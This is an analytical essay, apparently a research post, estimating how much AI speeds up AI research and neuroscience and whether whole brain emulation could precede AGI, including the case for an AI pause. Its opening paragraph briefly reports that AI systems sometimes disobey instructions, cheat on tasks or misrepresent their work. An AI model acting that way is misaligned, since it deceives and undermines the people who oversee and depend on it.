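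AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict better than experts which research ideas will work. But they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and they cannot complete some tasks, so people still have to step in.

METR's estimate does not depend on AI systems being inventive, because an assistant that never has an important idea can still double a researcher's output by writing code and running experiments. But models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI systems do all of the research, including coming up with new ideas, and a few successes do not establish that they can.

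AI was probably making research at Anthropic 1.3 to 2 times as fast by autumn 2026. The public evidence does not support a figure for OpenAI.

### From a faster pace to an accelerating one

The standard test for whether AI research compounds is whether r, the returns to research effort, would be above 1 once AI systems did all the research. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research once and the pace then held steady, AGI would arrive sooner, but the research would not be compounding.

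Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three areas of AI research. An r above 1 means that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If r is below 1, progress would fade. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. Forethought likewise finds that r is probably above 1.

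Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if these estimates are right. They average the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and g, the net feedback strength, is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, because recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training that often. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

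4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Seventeen months after AI systems take over all AI research, which has not happened yet, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the immediate jump in speed that a vastly larger workforce should cause.

The λ input of 1.40 looks wrong. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Correcting λ might not change the estimate of r, which is only the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. The table below keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ.

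| λ | g | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.39 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.19 | 87% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 91% | 44 |

The months in the last column are also proportional to the length of the first doubling. Patel and Han's gains multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or one doubling every 13 months. At that starting pace, 17 months would become about 50. That pace is probably too slow, since they studied small models and published methods, and the leading companies have better, unpublished methods. Still, with a plausible λ and a somewhat longer first doubling, the same r gives a period of several years.

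The value of r is uncertain too. Computing power grew quickly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps large models much more than small ones. Part of the apparent software progress may therefore have depended on added chips. If more than 28 percent of the measured growth rate depended on them, an r of 1.39 would fall below 1 for a fixed stock of chips.

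Other errors lead to underestimates of how much AI research speeds itself up. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and if a brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, more intelligent AI systems will help more than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill also have to measure research effort by counting the people who publish in an area, which could make r too high or too low.

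Training time sets another limit. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, every doubling from the third onwards takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, developers would have to improve the same model repeatedly after pretraining or make training much faster. Both are possible, but nobody knows how much either can help.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

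The calculation also assumes that automated researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine this assumption. They replace research effort E with a combination of research compute K and labour L:

E = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ > 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, for instance by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully. The condition for an explosion is then the usual one, r > 1.

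If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort. For example, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, a company that starts with one unit of chips and one of researchers can never more than double its research effort by adding researchers alone. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

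One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If replacing one with the other is easy, a company should shift strongly towards computing when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries. In the baseline specification, σ is 2.58, which implies that substitution is easy and that limited computing would not stop an intelligence explosion.

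Their other specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the best models get larger, a realistic test of a new idea may need more computing too. They therefore estimate how many near-full-scale experiments a company could run by dividing its research compute by the compute it uses for training. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

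The two results differ because the price of a unit of computing fell sharply relative to salaries, while the price of a full-scale experiment rose because training runs grew so quickly. Companies used far more computing per employee, as one would expect if it could replace labour. They also devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments despite the rising price, which would be expected if researchers could not do without them.

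Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company and year, which is a serious problem for the specification that depends on that number.

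The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest ones, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But a constant advantage does not affect whether software progress explodes. For it to explode, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. More efficient software would not be enough, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also lets developers train proportionally larger models.

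METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That is some evidence against a severe shortage of compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In addition, Anthropic's training compute was growing, while Whitfill and Wu ask what happens when compute is fixed.

### Limits to working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a million AI researchers would not be a million times as useful as one, because separate teams can discover the same algorithm. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) objects on these grounds to the standard equation, in which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity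 of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one round of improvements before starting the next.

AI research has similar sequences. Each step of a training run depends on the one before it, and more chips allow more runs at once without making any of them shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of one AI system should be easy to coordinate, since they start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly, but they also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

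Tools that divide up work and combine the results can let a project use more researchers. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one task, are an early example. Whether AI progress accelerates would then depend on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

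In the notation of the growth model, suppose usable research effort rises only as A^p, where A is software quality. Then g = λp − β. With Chan and colleagues' values, progress accelerates only if p is above 0.72. Nobody has measured p. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, which is why economists could leave this limit on usable effort out. But the economists' data come from fields where the number of researchers grew slowly.

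### Has the loop reached the threshold?

In July 2026, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below the threshold at which it sustains itself. By their strict definition, AI systems reach that threshold only if they can keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. No company has ever been in that position. Anthropic's recent acceleration happened while its inputs were growing, so even if AI caused most of it, the loop might fade if those inputs stopped growing. In September, Chan and colleagues agreed that AI had not yet reached the threshold but thought that newer systems were probably approaching it.

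Anthropic's 26 percent allows a crude comparison. If research effort rises roughly as A^s, where s is the automated share of the work, then by the same arithmetic as for p, s would have to exceed 72 percent. In August 2026 it was far below that. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for March and August would reach 72 percent around May 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last tasks AI systems take over will probably be the hardest to automate.

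Automation outside software could strengthen the loop. Davidson and colleagues simulate explosive growth by fully automating software research and slightly automating other sectors, so their result does not show what automating software research alone would do. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

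Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation leaves out other sectors, so it depends entirely on the value of g for software. g could be 0.39, as their averages imply, but it could also be negative, because two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r extend below 1. If Whitfill and Wu's less favourable specification is right, g is negative when the supply of chips is fixed.

### What companies could measure

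The companies already have much of the missing information. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this breakdown, along with the share of research contributions that AI systems make and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Researchers could also use the data to replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

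Outsiders could run some of the experiments. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Repeating the test with the same agents and different amounts of computing power would give a direct estimate of how well researchers can replace chips.

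A company could measure its speed multiplier by giving some randomly chosen teams only last year's AI tools. That would be expensive, and the tasks would have to be hard enough to show a difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The existing data series will also help. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should return to a slower decline once the backlog runs out. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, the company's index should keep rising at its new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. A strong feedback loop should raise that rate again, and the clearest sign of one would be an increase in the rate during a year when the company had hardly any new chips.

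## How far can AI tools speed up neuroscience?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, and neuroscientists can use many of the same tools. In the growth model, their gain depended on a fixed exponent, φ, so each time AI software became twice as good, neuroscience sped up by the same factor. That cannot hold for long in laboratory work, because better software doesn't make gels set or neurons grow faster.

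### The cap on speed-ups

Suppose that a research project takes ten years, and that a share s of the time goes to steps AI cannot shorten. If AI makes all the other steps k times as fast, the speed multiplier for the whole project is

m = 1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As k grows, m approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. If s is 0.5, the project can go at most twice as fast, so it still takes at least five years. If s is 0.2, it can go at most five times as fast, so it takes at least two years.

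| How much faster the other steps go | Whole project, s = 0.5 | Whole project, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.57 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 4.81 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 times | 4.98 times |
| No limit | 2 times | 5 times |

Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speedup. With s = 0.2, making the other steps ten times as fast cuts the project from ten years to 2.8. Going from 10 times to 100 saves almost nine more months, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than four weeks. By then the other steps take about three days in total, so a better AI system could shorten the project very little.

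This means that φ falls as AI improves. If k rises in proportion to the quality of AI software, φ equals the fraction of the project's current duration that goes to the steps AI speeds up:

φ = ((1−s)/k) / (s + (1−s)/k)

With s = 0.2, φ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.29 when k is 10 and to 0.04 when k is 100. In the earlier examples, neuroscience could keep up with AI if φ was at least g, which was 0.4. Here φ falls below 0.4 once k passes 6.

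Estimates for mapping the mouse brain follow this pattern. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that the map would take 17 years. According to Schons, imaging would have taken about five of those years, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously. If AI had reduced the time for everything else to zero, the map would still have taken about five years, a speed-up of about 3.4 times. To go much faster, a team would need more or better microscopes.

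### Tracing and proofreading

AI has saved the most work in tracing neurons through microscope images. Tracing software makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons. Google trained PATHFINDER on thousands of neuron reconstructions that people had checked, so it can reject joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape.

*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes an improvement to PATHFINDER. The researchers trained another model, MoGen, on 1,795 checked mouse axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) until experts could not tell its artificial fragments from real ones. Adding the artificial fragments to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors by 4.4 percent, which the researchers estimate would save 157 person-years of correction when mapping a whole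 mouse brain.

By the same arithmetic, a mouse brain would still need about 3,600 person-years of correction, compared with nearly 300,000 before PATHFINDER, which cut the work about 80-fold. That would still take more than 700 people five years, and a human brain is about a thousand times as large. Januszewski and Rieger still describe human checking as the most time-consuming step, so better AI can keep speeding up mapping for some time.

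Proofreading also gives neuroscience a small feedback loop, because each correction can help train the next program. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected over 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, and trained one model on both kinds of error. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) also propose automating proofreading, which they call the current bottleneck for maps made with electron microscopes. But once software makes almost no mistakes, further corrections will barely improve it, and tracing will take up too little of the total time for improvements to matter.

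### Analysis and modelling

AI is also making theoretical work much faster. In The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, the neuroscientist DePasquale recalls spending months fitting fairly standard models to collaborators' data. With a coding agent, an experimenter can now get a well-fitted model in an afternoon. Theorists can also try out ideas they would once have set aside because programming them took too long.

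The quality of this work is less certain. One of the seven neuroscientists who responded to DePasquale warns that AI-written code regularly appears to test an idea while containing errors or hidden assumptions. Another looks forward to models that absorb huge amounts of data, but adds that "Prediction is not understanding." In The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists vibe code*, an AI system did about as well as a competent first-year graduate student at reproducing well-known findings, such as how cells in the visual cortex respond to the angle of a line, but it was unclear whether the system could discover anything new.

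*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research agent that has gone further with prediction. A language model receives a dataset, a description of the problem and a way to score solutions. It writes a program, which the system runs and scores. The system then picks an earlier program for the model to improve, favouring those with high scores but sometimes choosing one it has explored less. Scores usually stop rising after 300 to 1,000 programs.

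The agent performed at expert level on one of its tests, ZAPBench, in which a program has to predict the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. Across all their tasks, Aygün and colleagues found that exploring a set of ideas took hours or days instead of weeks or months. They limit their forecast of much faster progress to fields where a computer can score the answers, and they distinguish improving a predictive model from discovering why something happens.

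Collecting the zebrafish data was far slower. Schons recounts that it took researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google about five years and hundreds of attempts to record one fish's neurons during behavioural tasks and then scan the same brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. If modelling had taken another six months, making it instantaneous would have sped up the whole project by only 10 percent.

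Better modelling also cannot recover information that the data do not contain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameter values, because different parameter values can produce the same activity. To choose between them, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off in a living animal and see what changes.

### Work on tissue and animals

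Software helps much less with the physical steps. The most detailed estimates of how long they take come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a LessWrong post by the user djbinder.

Imaging is slow because a microscope has to cover an enormous volume at very fine resolution. djbinder calculates that, at current speeds, electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain. Expansion microscopy would need about 900,000 with ordinary equipment, but perhaps 16,000 if combined with the fastest existing optics. AI might help engineers design such a microscope. Even with that design, finishing the scan in a month instead of a year would take 12 times as many microscopes, whatever software controlled them.

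Extra machines cannot shorten the chemical steps in preparing brain tissue. For expansion microscopy, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Each block has to soak in a gel, which takes around 12 hours to set, then expand in water and go through the gel a second time. Technicians could process blocks in parallel, but preparing a whole brain would still take at least several weeks.

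The rules by which synapses change are even slower to measure. Researchers would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, and read out their molecules. The readout kills the cell, so each neuron can be measured only once. To follow a change over a week, researchers have to compare many similar neurons measured at different times. Each batch takes one to three months to mature before use.

Recording from living animals is also difficult. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second, and the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons while it moves. Better tracking software could help, but Boyden and Kording, writing in The Transmitter, want several kinds of experiment on the same worm and data from many worms. That takes a great deal of laboratory work, even for such a small animal.

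Finally, researchers have to check the finished model. Testing whether an emulated mouse learns normally over a month requires a month of observations from real mice. Researchers can collect these in advance, but if the model fails in a way they did not foresee, they have to collect more data from animals.

### Schons's forecast

Schons's optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, but the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The first human emulation could therefore arrive anytime from the late 2040s to the end of the century. The costs could also easily be ten times his estimates.

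In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise put human brain emulation a few decades away. Its estimate is not independent support, because it draws on the 2025 report led by Schons, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

Schons expects AI to help enormously in places, but doubts that the gains will multiply along a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, and chemistry and physics set the pace. Doing it well takes years of practice, the equipment is expensive, and human brain tissue raises ethical problems. New findings about which molecules matter could also add work.

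Schons is right that gains in speed do not multiply across a sequence of steps. If AI makes two consecutive steps ten times as fast, the pair goes ten times as fast, not a hundred. But gains in reliability do multiply. If each of 20 steps works 95 percent of the time, an attempt succeeds 36 percent of the time, and a team needs almost three attempts on average. If each step works 99 percent of the time, an attempt succeeds 82 percent of the time. AI that caught mistakes early could save years without making any step faster. Many failures, however, happen while people handle tissue or animals, where AI has so far helped least.

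His dates already include some help from AI, because they are based on cost estimates in which software does nearly all of the proofreading within a few years. Dividing the roughly 22 years between now and the late 2040s by a speed multiplier that includes better tracing would therefore count the same improvement twice.

### If AGI existed today

Djbinder also estimates how long human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and soon led to superintelligent AI. Such systems would make tracing almost free and greatly improve experimental design, so the time required would depend on the physical work.

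| Step | Months | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 | Neurons need 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to test them |
| Mouse validation | 2–4 | Scanning a mouse takes weeks, and so does each repetition if the emulation behaves wrongly |
| Human scan | 2–4 | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, and imaging time depends on the number of microscopes |

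The low figure for functionalization assumes that computer simulations replace most of the experiments. If they do not, researchers might need three or four batches of neurons, which would take 6 to 12 months.

The steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse emulation cannot run properly without the rules for its synapses, and scanning a human brain destroys it, so a team would want to know beforehand that it was recording the right things. The ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. Djbinder estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than 12. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

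Seven to 20 months is surprisingly short. Compared with the roughly 22 years in Schons's optimistic forecast, it gives an s of only 3 to 8 percent and a cap between 13 and 38. The comparison is rough, partly because djbinder includes the rules for learning, while Schons's first human emulation might not need all of them. Money also explains part of the difference, since the fastest schedule requires about $10 billion of equipment to process thousands of blocks of tissue at once. Most of the time in Schons's forecast seems to go to raising money, training people and finding out what does not work. A sufficiently capable AI system might shorten much of that, though it could not make neurons mature faster.

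The estimate may still be too short. A three-month scan would need around 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Djbinder expects factories to build the microscopes while researchers work on functionalization, but lenses, lasers and cameras could run short. The schedule also leaves no time after the scan to test the emulated person. If the emulation ran at five times normal speed, observing one year of that person's life would take more than ten weeks.

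A better scanning method could shorten the schedule, but djbinder doubts that even superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally different one. Any such method would have to extract petabytes of information about a specific person from features 15 nanometres across. Two-photon microscopy reaches only about a millimetre into living brains. X-rays can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in pieces tens of micrometres wide. These limits are strong reasons to expect no quick replacement, though djbinder admits to not having looked hard for alternatives.

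### Why simulation could gain more than experiment

Researchers could simulate the molecules inside a synapse instead of growing neurons, and derive the rules from the simulation. For now this is far more expensive. Djbinder starts from a 2025 simulation of one signalling process in a single dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron that receives a signal. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-hours.

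The changes that matter for learning take minutes or hours and involve many more processes. Allowing for this, djbinder estimates that one useful simulation costs $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a laboratory measurement. djbinder summarizes the simulation as 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, but the price ranges imply a ratio anywhere from 200 to almost 70,000.

A simulation provides more information than a measurement because it shows every molecule at every moment, while a measurement shows one neuron's final state. Researchers might therefore need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than measurements, but experiments are probably still cheaper.

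Djbinder expects AI to help simulation more than laboratory experiments because better algorithms can reduce the computation each run needs. Better planning can reduce the number of both runs and experiments, but each laboratory measurement still requires somebody to grow, stimulate and image a neuron. Current simulations follow every molecule in steps of about a microsecond. If a few quantities, such as the average concentration of a protein, determine how a synapse changes, an AI system might find equations that skip nearly all of that computation.

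The argument is sound as far as cost goes, but a simulation still requires data on how tightly particular molecules bind and how fast they react. Researchers must either measure these values or calculate them from still more detailed simulations. Even in djbinder's fastest scenario, they have to confirm the results in at least one batch of real neurons. Simulation could therefore remove several rounds of growing neurons, but probably not the last one.

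Recent simulations of whole brain regions provide little evidence on this point. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model includes the structure of individual neurons and simulates the cortex at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it a technical feat but only a first step, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*.

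Schons describes an even larger model from 2024, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Both projects are evidence that computers can run equations for very large numbers of neurons, but neither was designed to discover the rules by which synapses change.

### Could AI reduce the physical work?

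The cap of 1/s holds only if the amount of physical work stays the same. If better planning yields the same knowledge from a third as many experiments, a project with s = 0.5 needs less than two years of laboratory time instead of five, and the cap rises from 2 to 6. Cutting the number of experiments can matter more than any further improvement in software.

*Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026) proposes that laboratories collect atlases, datasets complete enough to answer questions their makers never thought of, and let AI systems run the kind of virtual experiments Mineault described in 2024. Researchers would then need real animals mainly to test the best ideas. Work on the fruit fly supports the case for atlases. Schons describes a Berkeley group that used an existing map of the fly's wiring to model its response to sugar. The group did not have to map another fly, though it still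 compared the model with activity in real flies.

An atlas helps only with what its makers measured. If particular receptors turn out to matter, most existing wiring maps will not show them, and researchers will have to process new tissue. Existing datasets also have to be compatible with one another. The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* credits the first large AI models of brain data to fields that had already done the slow work of making their data compatible.

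Robots could take over much of the handling of brain tissue. Djbinder estimates that each block needs about an hour and a half of human attention, which adds up to roughly 900 workers for a year-long scan of a human brain. Robots would let a laboratory process more blocks at once, though djbinder puts the cost in the billions of dollars. They would help less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, because researchers would still have to wait for the gel or the neurons. The clearest gains from AI in 2025 and 2026 were in software for tracing, coding and prediction.

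Faster theorizing could reduce or increase the number of experiments needed. DePasquale hopes that researchers will use AI to reject weak models before anyone pays to test them. But AI systems can also produce many plausible models that researchers could tell apart only by experiment. DePasquale compares this with the 1860s, when chemists began using the spectroscope to identify elements by their light. They correctly proposed helium, but later also proposed coronium, and it took decades to explain the light attributed to this nonexistent element. An AI system that generated a thousand theories of how synapses change during learning could leave experimenters with more work than before.

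The largest saving would come from a reliable way to infer a neuron's activity from dead tissue, an approach that Schons considers speculative but surprisingly neglected. The zebrafish used for ZAPBench is a good test case because researchers recorded its brain activity and are now mapping the same brain's wiring. If programs given the finished map predict the activity of neurons whose recordings were withheld much better than programs without it, wiring could replace some recordings. If the map adds little, emulation will need more measurements from living animals or more molecular detail from dead tissue, and better AI software alone won't provide either.

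## What the asymmetry means for trying to get emulation first

A policy can bring emulation many years closer and still not make it arrive before advanced AI, because much of what speeds up neuroscience also speeds up AI research. Anyone who wants emulation to come first has to compare a policy's effects on both fields.

### The rule for order of arrival

Let W_N and W_A be the remaining work in neuroscience and AI, in years at today's pace. Let m_N and m_A be how many times faster than today each field moves, averaged over the time until AGI arrives. Emulation arrives first only if

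W_N / m_N < W_A / m_A

or, rearranged,

m_N / m_A > W_N / W_A

AI tools therefore help emulation win only if they speed up neuroscience more than AI research, by a factor above W_N / W_A.

Suppose, for illustration, that emulation has 22 years of work left, as in Schons's optimistic forecast, and that AGI has 10. If new tools triple the speed of both fields, emulation takes 7.3 years and AGI takes 3.3, so AGI still comes first. For emulation to come first, the factor by which neuroscience speeds up must be more than 2.2 times the factor for AI research. If AI research doubled its speed, neuroscience would have to become more than 4.4 times as fast.

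Other inputs give very different ratios. Schons allows that human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Such forecasts already include some acceleration, so they are only rough substitutes for years of work at today's pace. The table shows how much more neuroscience has to speed up than AI research.

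| Work left before AGI | Emulation needs 22 years | Emulation needs 42 years | Emulation needs 72 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.4 times | 8.4 times | 14.4 times |
| 10 years | 2.2 times | 4.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 20 years | 1.1 times | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |

The race is close only if AGI is about 20 years away and Schons's optimistic date is right.

### Better AI tools for everyone

The easiest policy is to keep improving general AI systems and let neuroscientists use them. AI companies already fund the improvements, and one good system can help with many stages of emulation research, from writing analysis code to planning experiments. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. People who want emulation soon and don't mind if AGI comes first have good reason to like this policy, since emulation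 arrives almost 15 years sooner under it in the example above.

General tools do much less for people who care whether emulation arrives before AI, because the tools also strengthen AI's own feedback loop, and AI research will probably gain more from them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that abundant AI labour would speed up fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Emulation requires both kinds of work, while AI researchers do nearly all of theirs on computers. The ratio m_N / m_A is therefore likely to be below 1, well short of the 2.2 that the example requires.

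The speed limit on laboratory work makes this worse as the tools improve. If neuroscience can move at most five times as fast as today, emulation comes second whenever AI research averages more than about 2.3 times today's speed (5 / 2.2). On Chan and colleagues' figures, AI research would double its speed within about ten months of full automation and then keep accelerating.

General tools that speed up both fields shorten the gap between AGI and emulation. In the example, tripling both speeds cuts the gap from 12 years to 4, so a government that paused AI just before AGI would need to sustain the pause for only 4 years. But that helps only if somebody pauses AI, and faster AI progress would leave less time to arrange a pause.

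### Tools and money reserved for neuroscience

Donors and governments could instead pay for things that help neuroscientists but are of little use to AI developers. This would raise m_N without raising m_A. Foresight Institute, which held the workshops on reordering the two technologies, has launched a grants programme for such work. Governments could do more. Chan and colleagues suggest that they steer AI towards neglected uses with tax incentives, computing power, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if somebody develops it). They have safety research and neglected diseases in mind, but a government could use the same methods to support brain mapping.

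The policy works best for specialized equipment and software, such as microscopes, robots that handle tissue, and programs that trace neurons. A better coding agent would not qualify, because AI companies would use it too.

Until simulation methods improve, money for laboratories would do more for brain emulation than reserved computing power. One percent of the AI chips that djbinder projects for the end of 2026 is 400,000 chips, which would cost about $7 billion to rent for a year. At current efficiency, they could run between 3,500 and 350,000 simulations of how a synapse changes. Even if each simulation were as informative as 100 laboratory measurements, 350,000 simulations would equal 35 million measurements, which laboratories could probably make for less than half the price.

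The main objection is that there may be too little time for the neuroscience. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, and all the doublings together take about 19 months. If laboratory work limits neuroscience to five times today's speed, researchers can complete at most about 8 years of work in those 19 months. They would have to finish the other 14 of the 22 years of work before AI systems took over AI research.

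Forecasts of when that will happen range from about the end of 2027 to 2032. Even with the later date, neuroscience would have to average almost three times today's pace starting now, then jump to five times today's pace, and AGI might already exist by then.

Donors could also pay for better experimental design, so that fewer experiments are needed. If this raised the limit on how much AI can speed up neuroscience from 5 times to 10 times, neuroscientists could complete up to 16 years of work in the same 19 months. To complete all 22 years of work, they would need a limit of about 14 times, so the steps that AI cannot shorten could take up no more than 7 percent of the current timetable.

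Funded neuroscience may also help AI developers, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, in which case m_A would rise after all. Donors who accept that argument might prefer to fund maps of the brain's wiring rather than research on how synapses change. Byrnes thinks such maps would do more good than harm.

### The case for pausing AI first

The most direct response to the asymmetry is to interrupt AI's feedback loop. During a complete pause, AGI gets no closer, so neuroscientists only have to achieve brain emulation before the pause ends, rather than outpace AI research.

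Emulation projects could keep speeding up even if AI models stopped improving, because many laboratories have yet to make full use of existing coding agents, tracing programs and prediction tools, and donors could buy more microscopes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a pause that would allow this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Under their agreement, people could keep using today's AI systems, and developers could keep building safe systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Programs for tracing neurons would presumably qualify.

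A pause could be valuable even if emulation failed. Scher and colleagues want a halt, potentially for decades, because they think developers are not on track to align superintelligence before somebody builds it, and their case does not depend on emulation. A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and concentration of power.

A long pause could also let emulation teams be more careful. A team racing against AGI might skip tests on monkeys, or rely on an emulated person after only a few weeks of observation. With more time, it could check whether the emulation still had the original person's character.

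If AI progress stops and neuroscience moves at three times today's pace, the 22 years of work take 7.3 years. If the pause has a constant hazard of 10 percent a year (the rate at which it collapses, given that it has lasted so far), its chance of lasting that long is e^(−0.1 × 7.3), or about 48 percent. The table gives the chances for other speeds and hazards.

| Speed of neuroscience | Time needed | 5% yearly hazard | 10% yearly hazard | 20% yearly hazard |
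|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 22 years | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 times | 11 years | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 times | 7.3 years | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| 5 times | 4.4 years | 80% | 64% | 41% |

Tripling the speed of neuroscience may be optimistic, because Schons's dates already assume much better tracing software. If emulation had 42 years of work left instead of 22, the pause would have to last 14 years even at triple speed. At a 10 percent annual hazard, it would have about a 25 percent chance of lasting that long.

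Emulation could still arrive first after the pause collapsed if AGI was some way off. In the example, AGI takes 3.3 years once AI research resumes at triple speed, so a 4-year pause would be enough, and the pause has a 67 percent chance of lasting that long. This assumes that AI developers made no progress during the pause. If they had worked in secret or stockpiled chips, AGI could follow much sooner.

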